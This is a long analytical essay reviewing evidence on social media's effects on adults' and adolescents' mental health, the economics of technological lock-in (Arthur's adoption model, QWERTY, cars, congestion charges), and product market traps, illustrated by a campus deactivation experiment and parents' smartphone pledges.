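In the 2020 deactivation experiment, described in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) also asked participants how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. Deactivating Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 s.d., enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.041 s.d., but this result was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a study of the 2022 French election, pooled its result with those of earlier experiments and found an average gain of 0.05 s.d.

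Quitting Facebook for a few weeks probably improves people's emotional state, but the effect is small. By comparison, the average psychological treatment improves it by 0.27 standard deviations. People who quit spent most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, on other phone apps. The experiment therefore mostly compared Facebook or Instagram with those apps, and using much less social media of any kind might have better or worse effects than these figures suggest.

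*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) comes closer to measuring the total effect by using Facebook's gradual expansion. Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges in stages before opening to the general public in September 2006. The study combined the dates of Facebook's arrival at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a student health survey. It compared the change in students' mental health when Facebook arrived at a college with the change over the same period at colleges where Facebook's availability did not change. This method removes the effects of lasting differences between colleges and of national events that affected all students alike.

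Students at each college got access to Facebook at about the same time and joined quickly, so the estimate includes effects that came through other students, which experiments on isolated individuals leave out. Mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations, equivalent to a two-percentage-point rise in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%. The harm was greater among students who might compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those who lived off campus and missed parties. Facebook's arrival also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank.

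The 0.085 estimate is larger than the 0.060 from the deactivation experiment, as one would expect if other people's use causes part of the harm, but I would not put much weight on the difference.

The two studies differed in their participants and questions, and Facebook in 2005 did not yet have a news feed. The design also cannot detect harm that spread beyond the campuses, because anything that affected all colleges equally does not create a difference between them. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades, but acknowledge that this estimate requires strong assumptions.

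### The dispute over adolescents

The most heated debate is about teenagers' mental health. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that smartphones and social media replaced much of children's play and face-to-face friendship in the early 2010s, and that this was a major cause of the rise in depression and anxiety, especially among girls. The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in a review in *Nature* that researchers had looked for large effects and mostly found none, or only small and mixed ones. She also suggested that the causation often runs the other way, with unhappy teenagers using social media more or differently.

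Recent evidence on the effects of the time teenagers spend on social media supports Odgers. *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?* (Cotton and Gleeson, 2026) describes the link between time spent and symptoms as weak. *Social media and young people's mental health* (Pedro, 2026) discusses a Swedish study that followed more than 3,000 young people for five years. Time on social media did not predict their later mental health after the researchers accounted for initial differences between them.

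The results look worse for social media when researchers measure how teenagers use it. *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike* (Dolan, 2026) describes a five-year study of more than 11,000 American adolescents. The study found that addiction-like use and depressive symptoms can reinforce each other in mid-adolescence, particularly among girls. If so, Haidt and Odgers could both be right about the direction of causation. The study found no such cycle for anxiety, which makes it harder to blame social media for both conditions.

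*One social media habit linked to anxiety and depression in teens* (Laws, 2026) reports on a Norwegian study of more than 4,000 adolescents, in which the tendency to compare oneself with others online accounted for 20–26% of the variation in symptoms of depression and two anxiety disorders. This is a strong association, but depression may itself make people more inclined to compare themselves with others. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 365 Australians aged 10 to 15, in which the direction of causation is also uncertain. Those who had started using social media younger had more symptoms, but age of first use accounted for only about 5% of the variation in anxiety and 3% in depression.

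Following people over time only partly solves this problem. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data on adults, the estimates differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions. This is a reason to be cautious about cohort studies, whether their findings are reassuring or worrying.

A small average effect can also conceal serious harm to a few people. If social media made 5% of teenagers worse off by one standard deviation and did not affect the rest, the average effect would be only 0.05 standard deviations. There are hints of such a pattern. Psychiatric News' *Reduced Social Media Use Improves Well-Being in High-Risk Young Adults* (2026) reports that cutting down may help young adults who already have symptoms of depression or anxiety. In the 2020 experiment, leaving Instagram seemed to benefit mainly women aged 18 to 24, although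 the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

Haidt and his collaborators also reply that the main harm happens to whole groups. A girl who deletes Instagram still goes to a school where social life takes place on it, so her own hours of use may have little to do with her mood. Studies that compare individuals can miss this kind of harm, so the small effects they find neither refute Haidt nor support him. The timing of the decline fits his theory, but other things changed in the same years, and Odgers points to causes such as economic hardship and the opioid epidemic. One index of young Americans' emotional state worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022, and nobody has shown how much of that came from social media. Age limits that apply to a whole country could provide better evidence.

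### Whether to act before the effects are understood

In "Stewardship of global collective behavior" (2021), Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues argued that society should not wait for this kind of question to be settled. Many of them study how animals behave in groups. A flock of birds can avoid a predator because natural selection has shaped how each bird responds to its neighbours. Humans evolved in small groups, but within a couple of decades social media connected billions of them, let information travel great distances almost unchanged, and gave algorithms a large role in choosing what they see. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no reason to expect such a system to produce accurate beliefs or good collective decisions on its own.

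"Stewardship of global collective behavior" argues that leaving social media alone is not neutral, since companies constantly redesign it for commercial reasons. The paper calls for the study of collective behaviour to become a "crisis discipline", like conservation biology, in which scientists advise on urgent problems before they fully understand them.

The point about neutrality is good, but the rest of the argument is weaker than it may seem. Lacking a reason to expect a good outcome doesn't give us a reason to expect a bad one. An emergency doctor knows roughly what her treatments do, while the effects of changing social media can be hard to predict. For example, showing the newest posts first seemed an obvious remedy, but on Facebook it increased people's exposure to untrustworthy sources.

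Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, gives a historical reason for doubt in "The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics" (2020). In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. People later had similar fears about television and video games. In Orben's account, the public becomes alarmed about a new technology, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no general theory to carry over from the last technology. Before they reach firm conclusions, a newer technology arrives and the public starts worrying about that instead. Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026) applies the word "panic" to social media and presents two large studies of children as further evidence against Haidt.

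Orben's history is a good reason not to treat public alarm as evidence. However, neither her history nor Henderson's correct prediction about leaded petrol settles whether the present alarm is justified. Her history also does not establish that radio and television were harmless, since the research on them often ended without a clear answer. Orben complains that the cycle delays useful policy, and she does not recommend doing nothing. Her concern is close to that of Bak-Coleman and colleagues. They differ more over urgency, because Orben's account suggests that scientists working under political pressure may produce many hurried studies but little knowledge.

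Governments could reduce this conflict by introducing corrections in a way that produces evidence. Facebook's gradual spread through American colleges happened to give Braghieri and colleagues a comparison that no experiment on individuals could provide. A regulator could create a similar comparison deliberately by phasing in a new rule region by region, measuring what happens in each, and keeping the power to reverse the rule. This would not work for effects that cross regional borders, such as changes in national news, but it would work better than another experiment in which volunteers quit social media while the people around them keep using it.

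### How strong the evidence is

| Claim | Standing | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a feed's ranking changes what people see | Well supported | Large experiments on several platforms |
| Leaving Facebook for a few weeks slightly improves adults' average well-being | Well supported | Pooled gain of about 0.05 s.d. |
| Time spent is a weak guide to a teenager's mental health | Fairly well supported | Cohort studies agree, but they are not experiments |
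| Hostile political posts increase dislike of the other party | Contested | One short experiment on X found it; broader feed changes on Facebook had no such effect |
| The political effects of a ranking algorithm outlast it | Contested | Plausible mechanism, but no test on the same people |
| Social media caused much of the decline in adolescent mental health | Contested | The timing fits, but individual effects are small and group effects unmeasured |
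| Size and direction of the effects that come through other people | Mostly unknown | The college study covers an early Facebook and only effects within campuses |
| Effects of many years of use | Unknown | The experiments lasted weeks or months |

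## Why established technologies are hard to reverse

Even if researchers settled every open question about social media, the power problem would remain, because billions of people already depend on the platforms. Economists have studied why established technologies persist, mostly through cases such as keyboards and railways, and they distinguish path dependence from lock-in. Path dependence means that today's outcome depends on the order of earlier choices, including accidental ones. It can be harmless, as when a country drives on the left for reasons nobody remembers. Lock-in is a state in which switching to an alternative alone would leave each user worse off, even if everyone would gain by switching together.

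### Arthur's model of adoption

The standard model comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur, who published its best-known version in 1989. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) introduced the idea with an imaginary island where cars arrive all at once and no rule tells drivers which side of the road to use. Drivers choose more or less at random at first, but once one side happens to get well ahead, everyone else follows. Nobody can predict which side will win, and the winner need not be the better one. After that, a small payment would not persuade any driver to change sides.

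In the model itself, people arrive one at a time and each makes a permanent choice between technologies A and B. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each technology's payoff is a personal preference plus r times the number of people who have already chosen it. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, gives Arthur's example, in which the favourite technology starts at 10, the other starts at 8, and r is 0.1:

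| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Person who prefers A | 10 + 0.1 × users of A | 8 + 0.1 × users of B |
| Person who prefers B | 8 + 0.1 × users of A | 10 + 0.1 × users of B |

A person who prefers B will choose A only if A's extra users make up for the preference gap of 2. Each extra user is worth 0.1, so A must lead by more than 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 users. Until either technology has that lead, everyone picks their favourite, and the lead goes up or down by one with equal probability. Eventually one technology gets more than 20 users ahead by chance, after 441 people on average. From then on, everyone chooses the leader.

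Luck alone decides the winner here, because the two sides are evenly matched. Stronger preferences improve a technology's chances but don't guarantee that it wins. If A's supporters had a preference gap of 3 and B's supporters had a gap of 1, A would win about three times in four.

The model also shows why subsidies fail if they come late. If A leads by 500, the next person who prefers B would gain 2 by choosing it but lose 0.1 × 500 = 50 by joining the smaller group, so they would need a subsidy of 48. That would reduce the lead only to 499. To reopen the competition, a government would have to pay every new arrival to choose B, including those who prefer A, until the lead fell back to 20. This would cost about 12,500, compared with about 25 if the government had started when the lead was 30.

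Arthur therefore advised a government that clearly prefers one technology to support it from the outset. But the government may not yet know which technology to prefer, which is the Collingridge dilemma again, and governments now face the same choice over AI. Arthur acknowledged that trying out many unproven technologies is expensive too. His result also depends on r being positive, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as it spreads, because engineers use up the best dam sites, so it does not shut out its competitors.

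Unlike subsidies, which work on one person at a time, a law can move everyone at once. Early on 3 September 1967, all traffic in Sweden moved from the left side of the road to the right. Sweden's neighbours already drove on the right, and overtaking was dangerous because so many Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left. No driver could safely have switched alone. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of voters had rejected the change.

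### QWERTY and its critics

In Arthur's basic model, lock-in disappoints half the population whichever technology wins, so lock-in does not show that society chose badly. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, described a real case in which he thought society had chosen badly. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, built a typewriter whose metal typebars jammed if the typist struck certain keys in quick succession. He rearranged the keys to reduce the jams, and in 1873 the manufacturer Remington took over production. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rivals soon found ways to avoid the jams, and some had more sensible keyboards. The middle row of one keyboard had ten letters that could spell more than 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

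David's explanation was touch typing, which teachers adapted to QWERTY from its arrival in the late 1880s. A typewriter is useful only with a typist who knows its layout, so each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines a better purchase, and each new machine made QWERTY a better skill to learn. Retraining typists was expensive and changing a keyboard was cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David concluded that the industry had standardised too early on "the wrong system". As evidence he cited wartime US Navy experiments in which typists who switched to August Dvorak's keyboard repaid the cost of their retraining within ten days.

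Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's keyboard. In *Typing Errors* (1996), their summary for the magazine *Reason*, they describe how they eventually found a Navy study that compared the two. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard became 75% faster, while 18 who practised on QWERTY became only 28% faster. However, the study took the first group's starting speed from a single test and the second group's from the average of four, by which time the QWERTY typists had already improved. This cut their measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, reportedly ran the experiment.

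In a more careful study for the US government in the 1950s, ten typists needed more than 100 hours of practice on Dvorak's keyboard to regain their old speed, and then improved more slowly than a matched group practising on QWERTY. Puffert reports that the ergonomic studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite give Dvorak an advantage of 2–6% at most, while the design expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10%. An advantage of that size may not justify 100 hours of retraining.

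Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that QWERTY was not an accident. Sholes could prevent jams by putting letters that rarely occur together on neighbouring typebars. In Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which has about 145,000 words, letters on neighbouring QWERTY typebars occur together only 146 times. With Dvorak's layout on the same machine, this would happen 2,358 times. QWERTY was therefore a very good solution to a problem that computers don't have. Galbraith and Kay think people keep it because the alternatives offer too little improvement, but their efficiency comparison covers only ten common letter pairs and five common triplets.

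The dispute over theory matters more for social media than the dispute over typing speeds. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis examined another of Arthur's examples, in which everyone has the same preferences. Technology A is worth 10 to a new user, plus 0.1 for each earlier user of A. Technology B is worth 4, plus 0.3 for each earlier user of B. The first person chooses A, which makes A even more attractive to the next person, so everyone after that chooses A too. A hundred people get a total value of 1,495 this way, but they would have got 1,885 if they had all chosen B.

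Liebowitz and Margolis reply that such a loss is a business opportunity. A company that owned B could sell it below cost at first and raise the price later. In this example, subsidies totalling 63 to the first 20 customers would be enough, because later customers would prefer B to A without a subsidy. Harmful lock-in would therefore require that someone knows B is better but nobody can profit from knowing it. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that people often make choices that turn out badly, but they count lock-in as a market failure only if a practical remedy exists and the market does not use it. They doubt that this happens much. Puffert answers that early adopters usually cannot foresee the payoffs, so the losses can be large and real even if nobody could have avoided them.

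Laboratory experiments have not settled whether people get stuck on inferior technologies. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes an experiment by Hossain and Morgan in which participants chose between competing platforms. In 60 rounds, they never got stuck on the worse one, even when it had a head start. Heggedal and Helland (2012), in *Ongoing quest for QWERTY*, reproduced this result but found that it no longer held when they raised some of the payoffs for failing to coordinate. The original finding may therefore reflect the particular payoffs used more than how markets behave.

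David's account of how a keyboard becomes a standard still looks right to most people, but his evidence of a large loss has not held up. Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger case about whether typists should switch. They are also right that an owner with foresight can sometimes rescue a better product. That remedy is much weaker against systemic effects, because a company that can charge its customers for a faster keyboard cannot charge the public for cleaner air or calmer politics. Smog is an externality, a harm to people who took no part in the choice that caused it, and removing it may not be profitable.

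Divided ownership can keep a costly arrangement in place even without an externality of that kind. British railways used small, antiquated coal wagons, many of them owned by the mines, well into the twentieth century. Puffert cites Peter Scott's finding that larger wagons under railway ownership would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But the law required the railways to carry the old wagons at set rates or compensate their owners, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised both the railways and the mines. American railways, by contrast, agreed on a common track width fairly quickly, largely through voluntary cooperation, once long-distance traffic made the benefit obvious.

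### What the model leaves out

In Arthur's model, people follow others in adopting a technology only because wider use makes it more valuable. The coal wagons persisted partly for other reasons, and the car still does.

One reason established technologies are hard to reverse is sunk infrastructure. Roads and suburbs built around the car last for decades, and someone who lives 20 miles from work and far from a station will keep driving even if petrol becomes much more expensive. Complementary businesses also make the car harder to give up. Supermarkets move to the edge of town because their customers drive, the shops in the centre close, and then people without cars need one to buy food.

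People also drive out of habit, without considering the alternatives. A 2014 strike in London provided good evidence of how strong travel habits are. It closed many Underground stations for two days and forced commuters to find other routes. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017) found that about 5% of them kept to their new routes afterwards. These commuters had apparently been taking a worse route for years and tried a better one only because of the strike.

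Finally, Parson stresses that some groups have a political stake in keeping the technology. Carmakers, their workers and motorists all defend the car, and motorists are a majority of adults in most rich countries. Opposition this broad is harder to overcome than a company's lobbying, because the people a correction would burden are also the voters who would have to approve it.

### Safer cars and continued dependence on them

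American law changed the car itself quickly. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), Ralph Nader accused manufacturers of neglecting safety. Congress passed a vehicle safety act in 1966, and the first federal standards applied to cars built from January 1968. They required seat belts and steering columns that would collapse in a crash instead of spearing the driver. Every manufacturer selling cars in the US had to comply, so no company lost sales by bearing the cost of these features alone. Nobody had to move house or change jobs, and the old cars gradually wore out.

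US road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from about 5.5 in 1966 to 1.26 in 2023. Better roads, better emergency care and less drunk driving account for some of the decline. Charles Kahane of the US road safety agency estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technology had saved about 613,000 lives since 1960. But Americans now drive about three and a half times as far as in 1966, so annual deaths have fallen only from about 51,000 to 41,000. As with the lead in Mumbai's petrol, growth in use offset much of the reduction in harm per unit of use.

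Habits changed more slowly than the equipment. In the early 1980s only about one American in seven wore a seat belt, even though nearly every car had them. States began requiring people to wear them in 1984, and use has since risen above 90%.

The safety standards did not address dependence on cars, which grew. About 64% of American workers commuted by car in 1960 and about 85% in 2019.

The Netherlands had more success in reducing dependence on cars, which it did by changing its streets. More than 3,000 people died on Dutch roads in 1971, including over 400 children, and a protest movement called Stop de Kindermoord ("stop the child murder") demanded safer streets. The 1973 oil crisis gave the government another reason to discourage driving. Towns began to redesign residential streets so that people had to drive slowly, and the law recognised these streets in 1976. Over the following decades,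 towns built separate cycle paths and lowered speed limits, often when a street was due for repair anyway. About 700 people a year now die on Dutch roads. Cycling, which had declined since the 1950s, recovered and now accounts for more than a quarter of all trips.

The Dutch started with flat land, compact towns and many people who still cycled, so other countries should not expect the same results from the same street designs. The number of cars in the country still rose, from roughly 2.5 million in 1970 to about 9 million today, but the new streets made a car unnecessary for many short journeys. This change took about as long as rebuilding the street network.

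### Congestion charges in Stockholm and New York

A congestion charge can work much faster because it uses existing streets. In January 2006 Stockholm began a seven-month trial in which drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor, depending on the time of day, whenever they crossed into or out of the inner city on a weekday. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22% compared with the year before. Most of the traffic came back when the trial ended in July, but a little did not, perhaps because some people had found alternatives they liked. The charge became permanent in August 2007 and traffic again fell by about a fifth, a sequence that is hard to explain by anything except the charge.

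Public opinion changed too. Only about a third of Stockholm's residents supported the charge shortly before the trial. In the referendum after it, in September 2006, 53% of the city's voters were in favour, and by 2011 support was around 70%. Some of the later increase may reflect resignation to the policy. Suburban drivers were less enthusiastic, and most neighbouring municipalities that held their own votes rejected the charge. Edinburgh, unlike Stockholm, held its referendum before anyone had tried the scheme. In that 2005 vote, 74% were against, and the city never introduced the charge.

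New York's congestion charge began in January 2025 after the state's governor delayed it, and most drivers pay $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak times. King (2026), in *NYC Congestion Pricing Cut EMS Response Times By Over A Minute*, reports that ambulances arrived faster and passenger vehicle traffic fell by 21%. Kessler (2026), in *A Congestion Pricing Victory Lap*, writes for a group that supports the charge and cites research that found traffic speeds in the zone rose by 11%. He adds that polls turned in the charge's favour almost as soon as it started, as they had in Stockholm.

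The results over a longer period are less clear. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) finds that fewer vehicles are entering the zone than in the first year, but that measures of speed conflict. The city's figure, based on yellow taxis, has fallen, while the state's before-and-after figures have risen. A study using Google Maps data estimates that traffic in the zone is faster than it would have been without the charge. This is the relevant comparison, but nobody can observe how fast traffic would have been without the charge, so that speed has to be estimated.

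The charge has so far had little or no effect on air pollution. Spangler (2026), in *After 1 year, congestion pricing in Manhattan did not significantly improve air*, reports that almost none of the changes the city measured in the first year were statistically significant. Warren (2026), in *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds*, notes that the city's health department found no increase in pollution along the highways that drivers would use to avoid the toll, though opponents had predicted one. The best-supported benefit is fewer vehicles in the zone, while faster traffic is likely but less certain.

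Both cities have extensive public transport, so drivers who objected to the charge could switch to the train right away. In a city without it, the charge would mostly collect money from people who had no alternative to driving.

### The same ties in social media

Social media has its own version of each of these ties:

| Tie | Cars | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| Other users | Shops and jobs move to where drivers can reach them | Friends, clubs and schools use the platform |
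| Sunk investment | Roads and suburbs | Accumulated data and the models trained on it |
| Complementary businesses | Garages and out-of-town supermarkets | Creators and advertisers |
| Habit | Driving without considering the bus | Opening an app without deciding to |
| Political stake | Motorists and carmakers | Users, creators and platforms |

Contacts are the tie that most resembles Arthur's model. However, while a new driver on Arthur's island cares how many people drive on each side, a new user of a social network mostly cares which people are on it, because even a very large service is not much use to someone whose friends are elsewhere. A small group of friends could agree to move together, which is the kind of coordination Liebowitz and Margolis expect. But each of them also has relatives, colleagues and other friends who would have to move too. Some may therefore stay on a product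 they would prefer did not exist, which economists call a product market trap.

A leading platform can still be overtaken. W. Brian Arthur of the Santa Fe Institute gives Facebook's victory over Myspace as an example of how a company that gets ahead can lock in a market. However, Myspace was ahead first, and Facebook overtook it in American visitors only in 2009. Many people had not yet joined any social network, so Facebook could grow without winning over all of Myspace's users. TikTok grew later, when most people already had accounts elsewhere, by filling its feed with videos from strangers. New users did not need friends there, so their existing contacts on Facebook gave it less of an advantage.

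Both newcomers also came to depend on advertising and engagement-based ranking. Users have repeatedly left one company for another without escaping this design. Competition between platforms is therefore weak evidence that users can correct a harm the platforms share.

Creators, who make videos and posts for a living, are in a similar position to the early typists. They have learned what a particular platform's algorithm rewards, and they cannot take their followers if they leave. Many reduce the risk by posting on several platforms. Interoperability rules, which would let users of one service reach users of another, could make people less dependent on a particular platform to reach their followers and contacts, without anyone having to move first.

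Advertisers are less attached to any one platform, because they will go wherever people spend their time. But they would lose from a correction that reduced that time on every platform or made it harder to target likely buyers. A small business that finds most of its customers through Instagram may oppose such a correction as strongly as Meta does.

Accumulated data favours existing companies and the current design of their platforms. A platform with years of records can predict clicks better than a newcomer can, and better predictions attract more users, who generate more records. Those records contain much less about what people were later glad to have seen, so a company that wanted to rank posts by that standard would still have to collect much of the data.

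A platform's users may be unable to stop a law but still make a government reluctant to enforce it. In March 2024, TikTok urged its American users to call Congress about a bill to force its Chinese owner to sell it. Calls flooded members' offices, but a House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day. The bill became law in April, but after it took effect in January 2025, President Trump repeatedly postponed its enforcement.

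These ties hinder some corrections more than others. A binding rule on how platforms rank posts would resemble the car safety standards of 1968. It would leave people's contacts and followers in place, and because companies already change their feeds constantly, it could take effect much faster than new cars replaced old ones. The main resistance would come from the companies and advertisers that lose money. Reducing people's dependence on the platforms would be more like rebuilding Dutch streets, because people would need an alternative. Stockholm's temporary trial suggests that people can come to support a measure they would have voted against beforehand. But a driver there could switch to the bus without others doing the same, whereas a teenager gains much less from quitting Instagram if others stay.

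## Why users cannot correct social media one by one

Leaving correction to users works only if people give up products they dislike. This fails in a product market trap, where many people wish a product did not exist but still use it because staying off it while others use it would be worse. An experiment on American college students suggests that TikTok and Instagram are such traps for many of them.

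### How the trap works

Suppose a student would be happiest if a certain app did not exist. The invented figures below show how her well-being, compared with a world without the app, depends on how many other students use it.

| Share of other students on the app | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She stays out | 0 | −4 | −8 | −12 | −16 |
| She joins | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

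People who like the app join first. Someone who doesn't like it stays out, but she starts to miss invitations and jokes, and each new user makes staying out a little worse. Once more than 62.5% of the others have joined, she is better off joining too, which makes staying out slightly worse for the next person. When everyone is on the app, she is 6 points better off than if she quit alone, but 10 points worse off than if the app had never existed.

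Economists usually value a free service by asking how much money people would need to give it up while everyone else keeps using it. An economist using that method on this student would measure the 6 points and conclude that the app benefits her. Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth argue in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (*American Economic Review*, 2025) that this is the wrong comparison for judging the product as a whole. They write u(1, X) for a person's well-being as a user when a share X of other people use the product, and u(0, X) for the same person's well-being as a non-user. They set well-being in a world without the product to zero. The person is in a trap if u(1, X) is greater than u(0, X) but less than zero.

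In an ordinary network effect, such as Uber's, each new driver makes the service more useful to passengers but does little harm to people who never use it. In the trap, new users make staying out worse, whether or not they make the app any better. Either process can make a platform grow quickly, so we can't tell from its growth which one is causing it.

The trap is also different from addiction, though a person can be both addicted and trapped. Someone addicted to an app may want to quit even if everybody else stays, and a tool that locks her account could help. The student in the table has no problem with self-control and would refuse such a tool, because quitting alone would leave her 6 points worse off.

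### The campus experiment

Bursztyn and colleagues recruited the students online in the summer of 2023. The main results come from 371 TikTok users, 235 Instagram users, 272 users of map apps and several hundred people who did not use the platform in question. The researchers first asked users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while other students kept theirs.

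To encourage honest answers, the researchers said that they would pick one student at each university and have a computer draw a sum of money. If the sum was at least as much as the student had asked for, the student would receive all of it and have to leave the platform. Otherwise there would be no deal. Asking for too much could not raise the payment, but it could lose the student a deal worth taking. The researchers planned to check profiles and screenshots of phone use to confirm that people stayed off the platform.

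The second question was the same, except that the researchers would also offer to pay all the other participating students at the university to leave. For the third, they said that one randomly chosen student would decide whether all the participants left or stayed, and would be offered money to choose one of the options. A student who turned down $20 so that everyone would leave was in effect paying $20 for it. The others would receive the amounts they had asked for, so the decision would not cost them money.

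| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment users wanted if others were also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |
| Non-users who would pay for everyone to leave | 83% | 56% |

About 90% of users wanted to be paid to leave on their own, so by the usual measure both platforms look valuable. But the average user would have paid to leave for a month if everyone else left too.

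The researchers also asked users who would prefer a world without the platform why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the most common reason, given by 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users. The TikTok users also often mentioned addiction (33%) and entertainment (31%). About a third of the same people said they would not mind much if they were the only one to leave, so fear of missing out probably explains much of their continued use, but not all of it.

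Map apps served as a comparison because few people feel left out when their friends use Google Maps. Only 5% of respondents wanted a world without map apps, and the average value they placed on the apps stayed positive even when the question was about everyone giving them up. That value still fell, so part of the fall for social media may reflect a general dislike of phones or technology companies, but the fall was significantly larger for Instagram than for maps.

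### Limits of the experiment

The campus-wide break never took place. The researchers had said they would run it only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, but they fell far short. The survey company's panel included on average about 7% of undergraduates at the universities involved. In the 2024 manuscript of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn and colleagues concede that their approach "may come close to the boundary of deception". Students in the Instagram and maps surveys put the chance of a campus-wide break at about 45% on average, so many took it seriously. Still, they had weaker financial incentives when answering about everyone leaving than when answering about leaving alone.

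A break on one campus also differs from a world without TikTok, because people elsewhere would have kept making videos and the students could have kept in touch on other apps. Although 60% of TikTok users would have paid for the campus break, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. Some may have liked the idea of a month off together without wanting TikTok to disappear for good. For Instagram, the gap was reversed, with 57% preferring a world without it and 46% willing to pay for the break.

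Users varied widely around these averages. The median TikTok user would have paid $10 for everyone to leave, while the median Instagram user would have wanted to receive $10. The Instagram average depends heavily on a few people. Seventeen students who used no other platform would have paid $44 on average, and the other 218 only $3, so the 17 account for about half the total. The evidence for a trap is therefore considerably stronger for TikTok than for Instagram.

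Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users the researchers approached agreed to join the deactivation study. Those who refused probably liked the platforms more. Even so, 39% of the people who refused the Instagram study would have preferred a world without Instagram. Weighting participants and refusers by their numbers suggests that about 47% of all the Instagram users approached would have preferred this, compared with 57% of participants.

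College students are not typical users either. For *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025), Aral, Benzell and colleagues surveyed 19,923 Americans and found that the average user valued Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X at $78 to $101 a month each. They attribute only 8–24% of this value to users' direct connections with other people. But they asked how much people would need to be paid to leave a platform while others stayed, so their figures cannot show whether older adults would prefer these platforms not to exist. Nobody has yet run the campus experiment on a representative sample of the public.

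Some of the researchers also have a commercial interest in the subject. The policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (2026) discloses that members of the team founded Nomo, a company that works with retailers and other firms to encourage groups of people to take breaks from social media together. This is another reason to want an independent replication, though it does not make their results wrong.

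### Parents' pledges and school phone rules

Trapped users could agree to leave together, and the student in the table would keep such an agreement because she would have no reason to use the app once the others had left. But among the real students, about 70% of users still wanted money to leave even after hearing that the researchers would offer to pay the others to leave. Bursztyn and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by using the app whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if nobody used it. A voluntary agreement among such people will tend to fail unless someone enforces it.

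Parents can enforce an agreement about young children because they decide whether to buy the phone. In the United States, the Wait Until 8th campaign asks families to delay buying a smartphone until their child is about 13 or 14. In Britain, Smartphone Free Childhood asks parents to sign a "Parent Pact" promising no smartphone before 14 and no social media before 16. The campaign publishes the number of signatures at each school, so parents can see that other children will also go without a smartphone. By early 2026, more than 165,000 parents had signed.

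In *Smartphones and children's mental health*, Veramendi (2026) compared 329 English primary schools, where at least a fifth of families had signed, with similar schools where fewer than 5% had. Over the next two years, the first group of schools recorded about 8% fewer pupils with social, emotional or mental health needs than it otherwise would have. Disability benefit claims for children with psychiatric conditions, which a government department decides, were about 6% lower in the same areas. Claims fell more among children aged 5 to 10 than among older children, most of whom already had phones. Adult depression in these areas did not change, so a general improvement in local health is a less likely explanation.

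These results are encouraging, but there is reason to doubt that the pact caused all of the difference. Parents who sign are unusually engaged and may have made other changes at the same time. Benefit claims were also already about 4% lower in 2024, even though three of that year's four counts came before the campaign launched the pact in September. Local groups of parents had been forming since February and might have had an earlier effect, but the number of children on a long-term benefit normally changes slowly. For the school records, two alternative statistical methods gave smaller estimates, with margins of error that just included zero.

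Even if the pact caused the improvement, the study does not show that acting together was the reason. The effect was larger at schools where more parents had signed. This could be because children benefit when their classmates do not have phones, or only because each child benefits from not having one and more children at those schools went without. Most of the children were also too young for social media accounts, so the study is mainly evidence about smartphones.

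The pact's reach is also limited. Only 372 of about 16,700 state primary schools had signatures from a fifth of their families, and these schools were mostly in affluent areas. Veramendi reports that success usually depended on at least one determined parent, and that campaigns could stall when this parent seemed to be judging the others. At one school in St Albans, the share of final-year pupils with a smartphone fell from 75% to 12% within a year. A voluntary pledge can therefore change behaviour greatly where parents are keen, but it does much less for children whose schools have no such parents.

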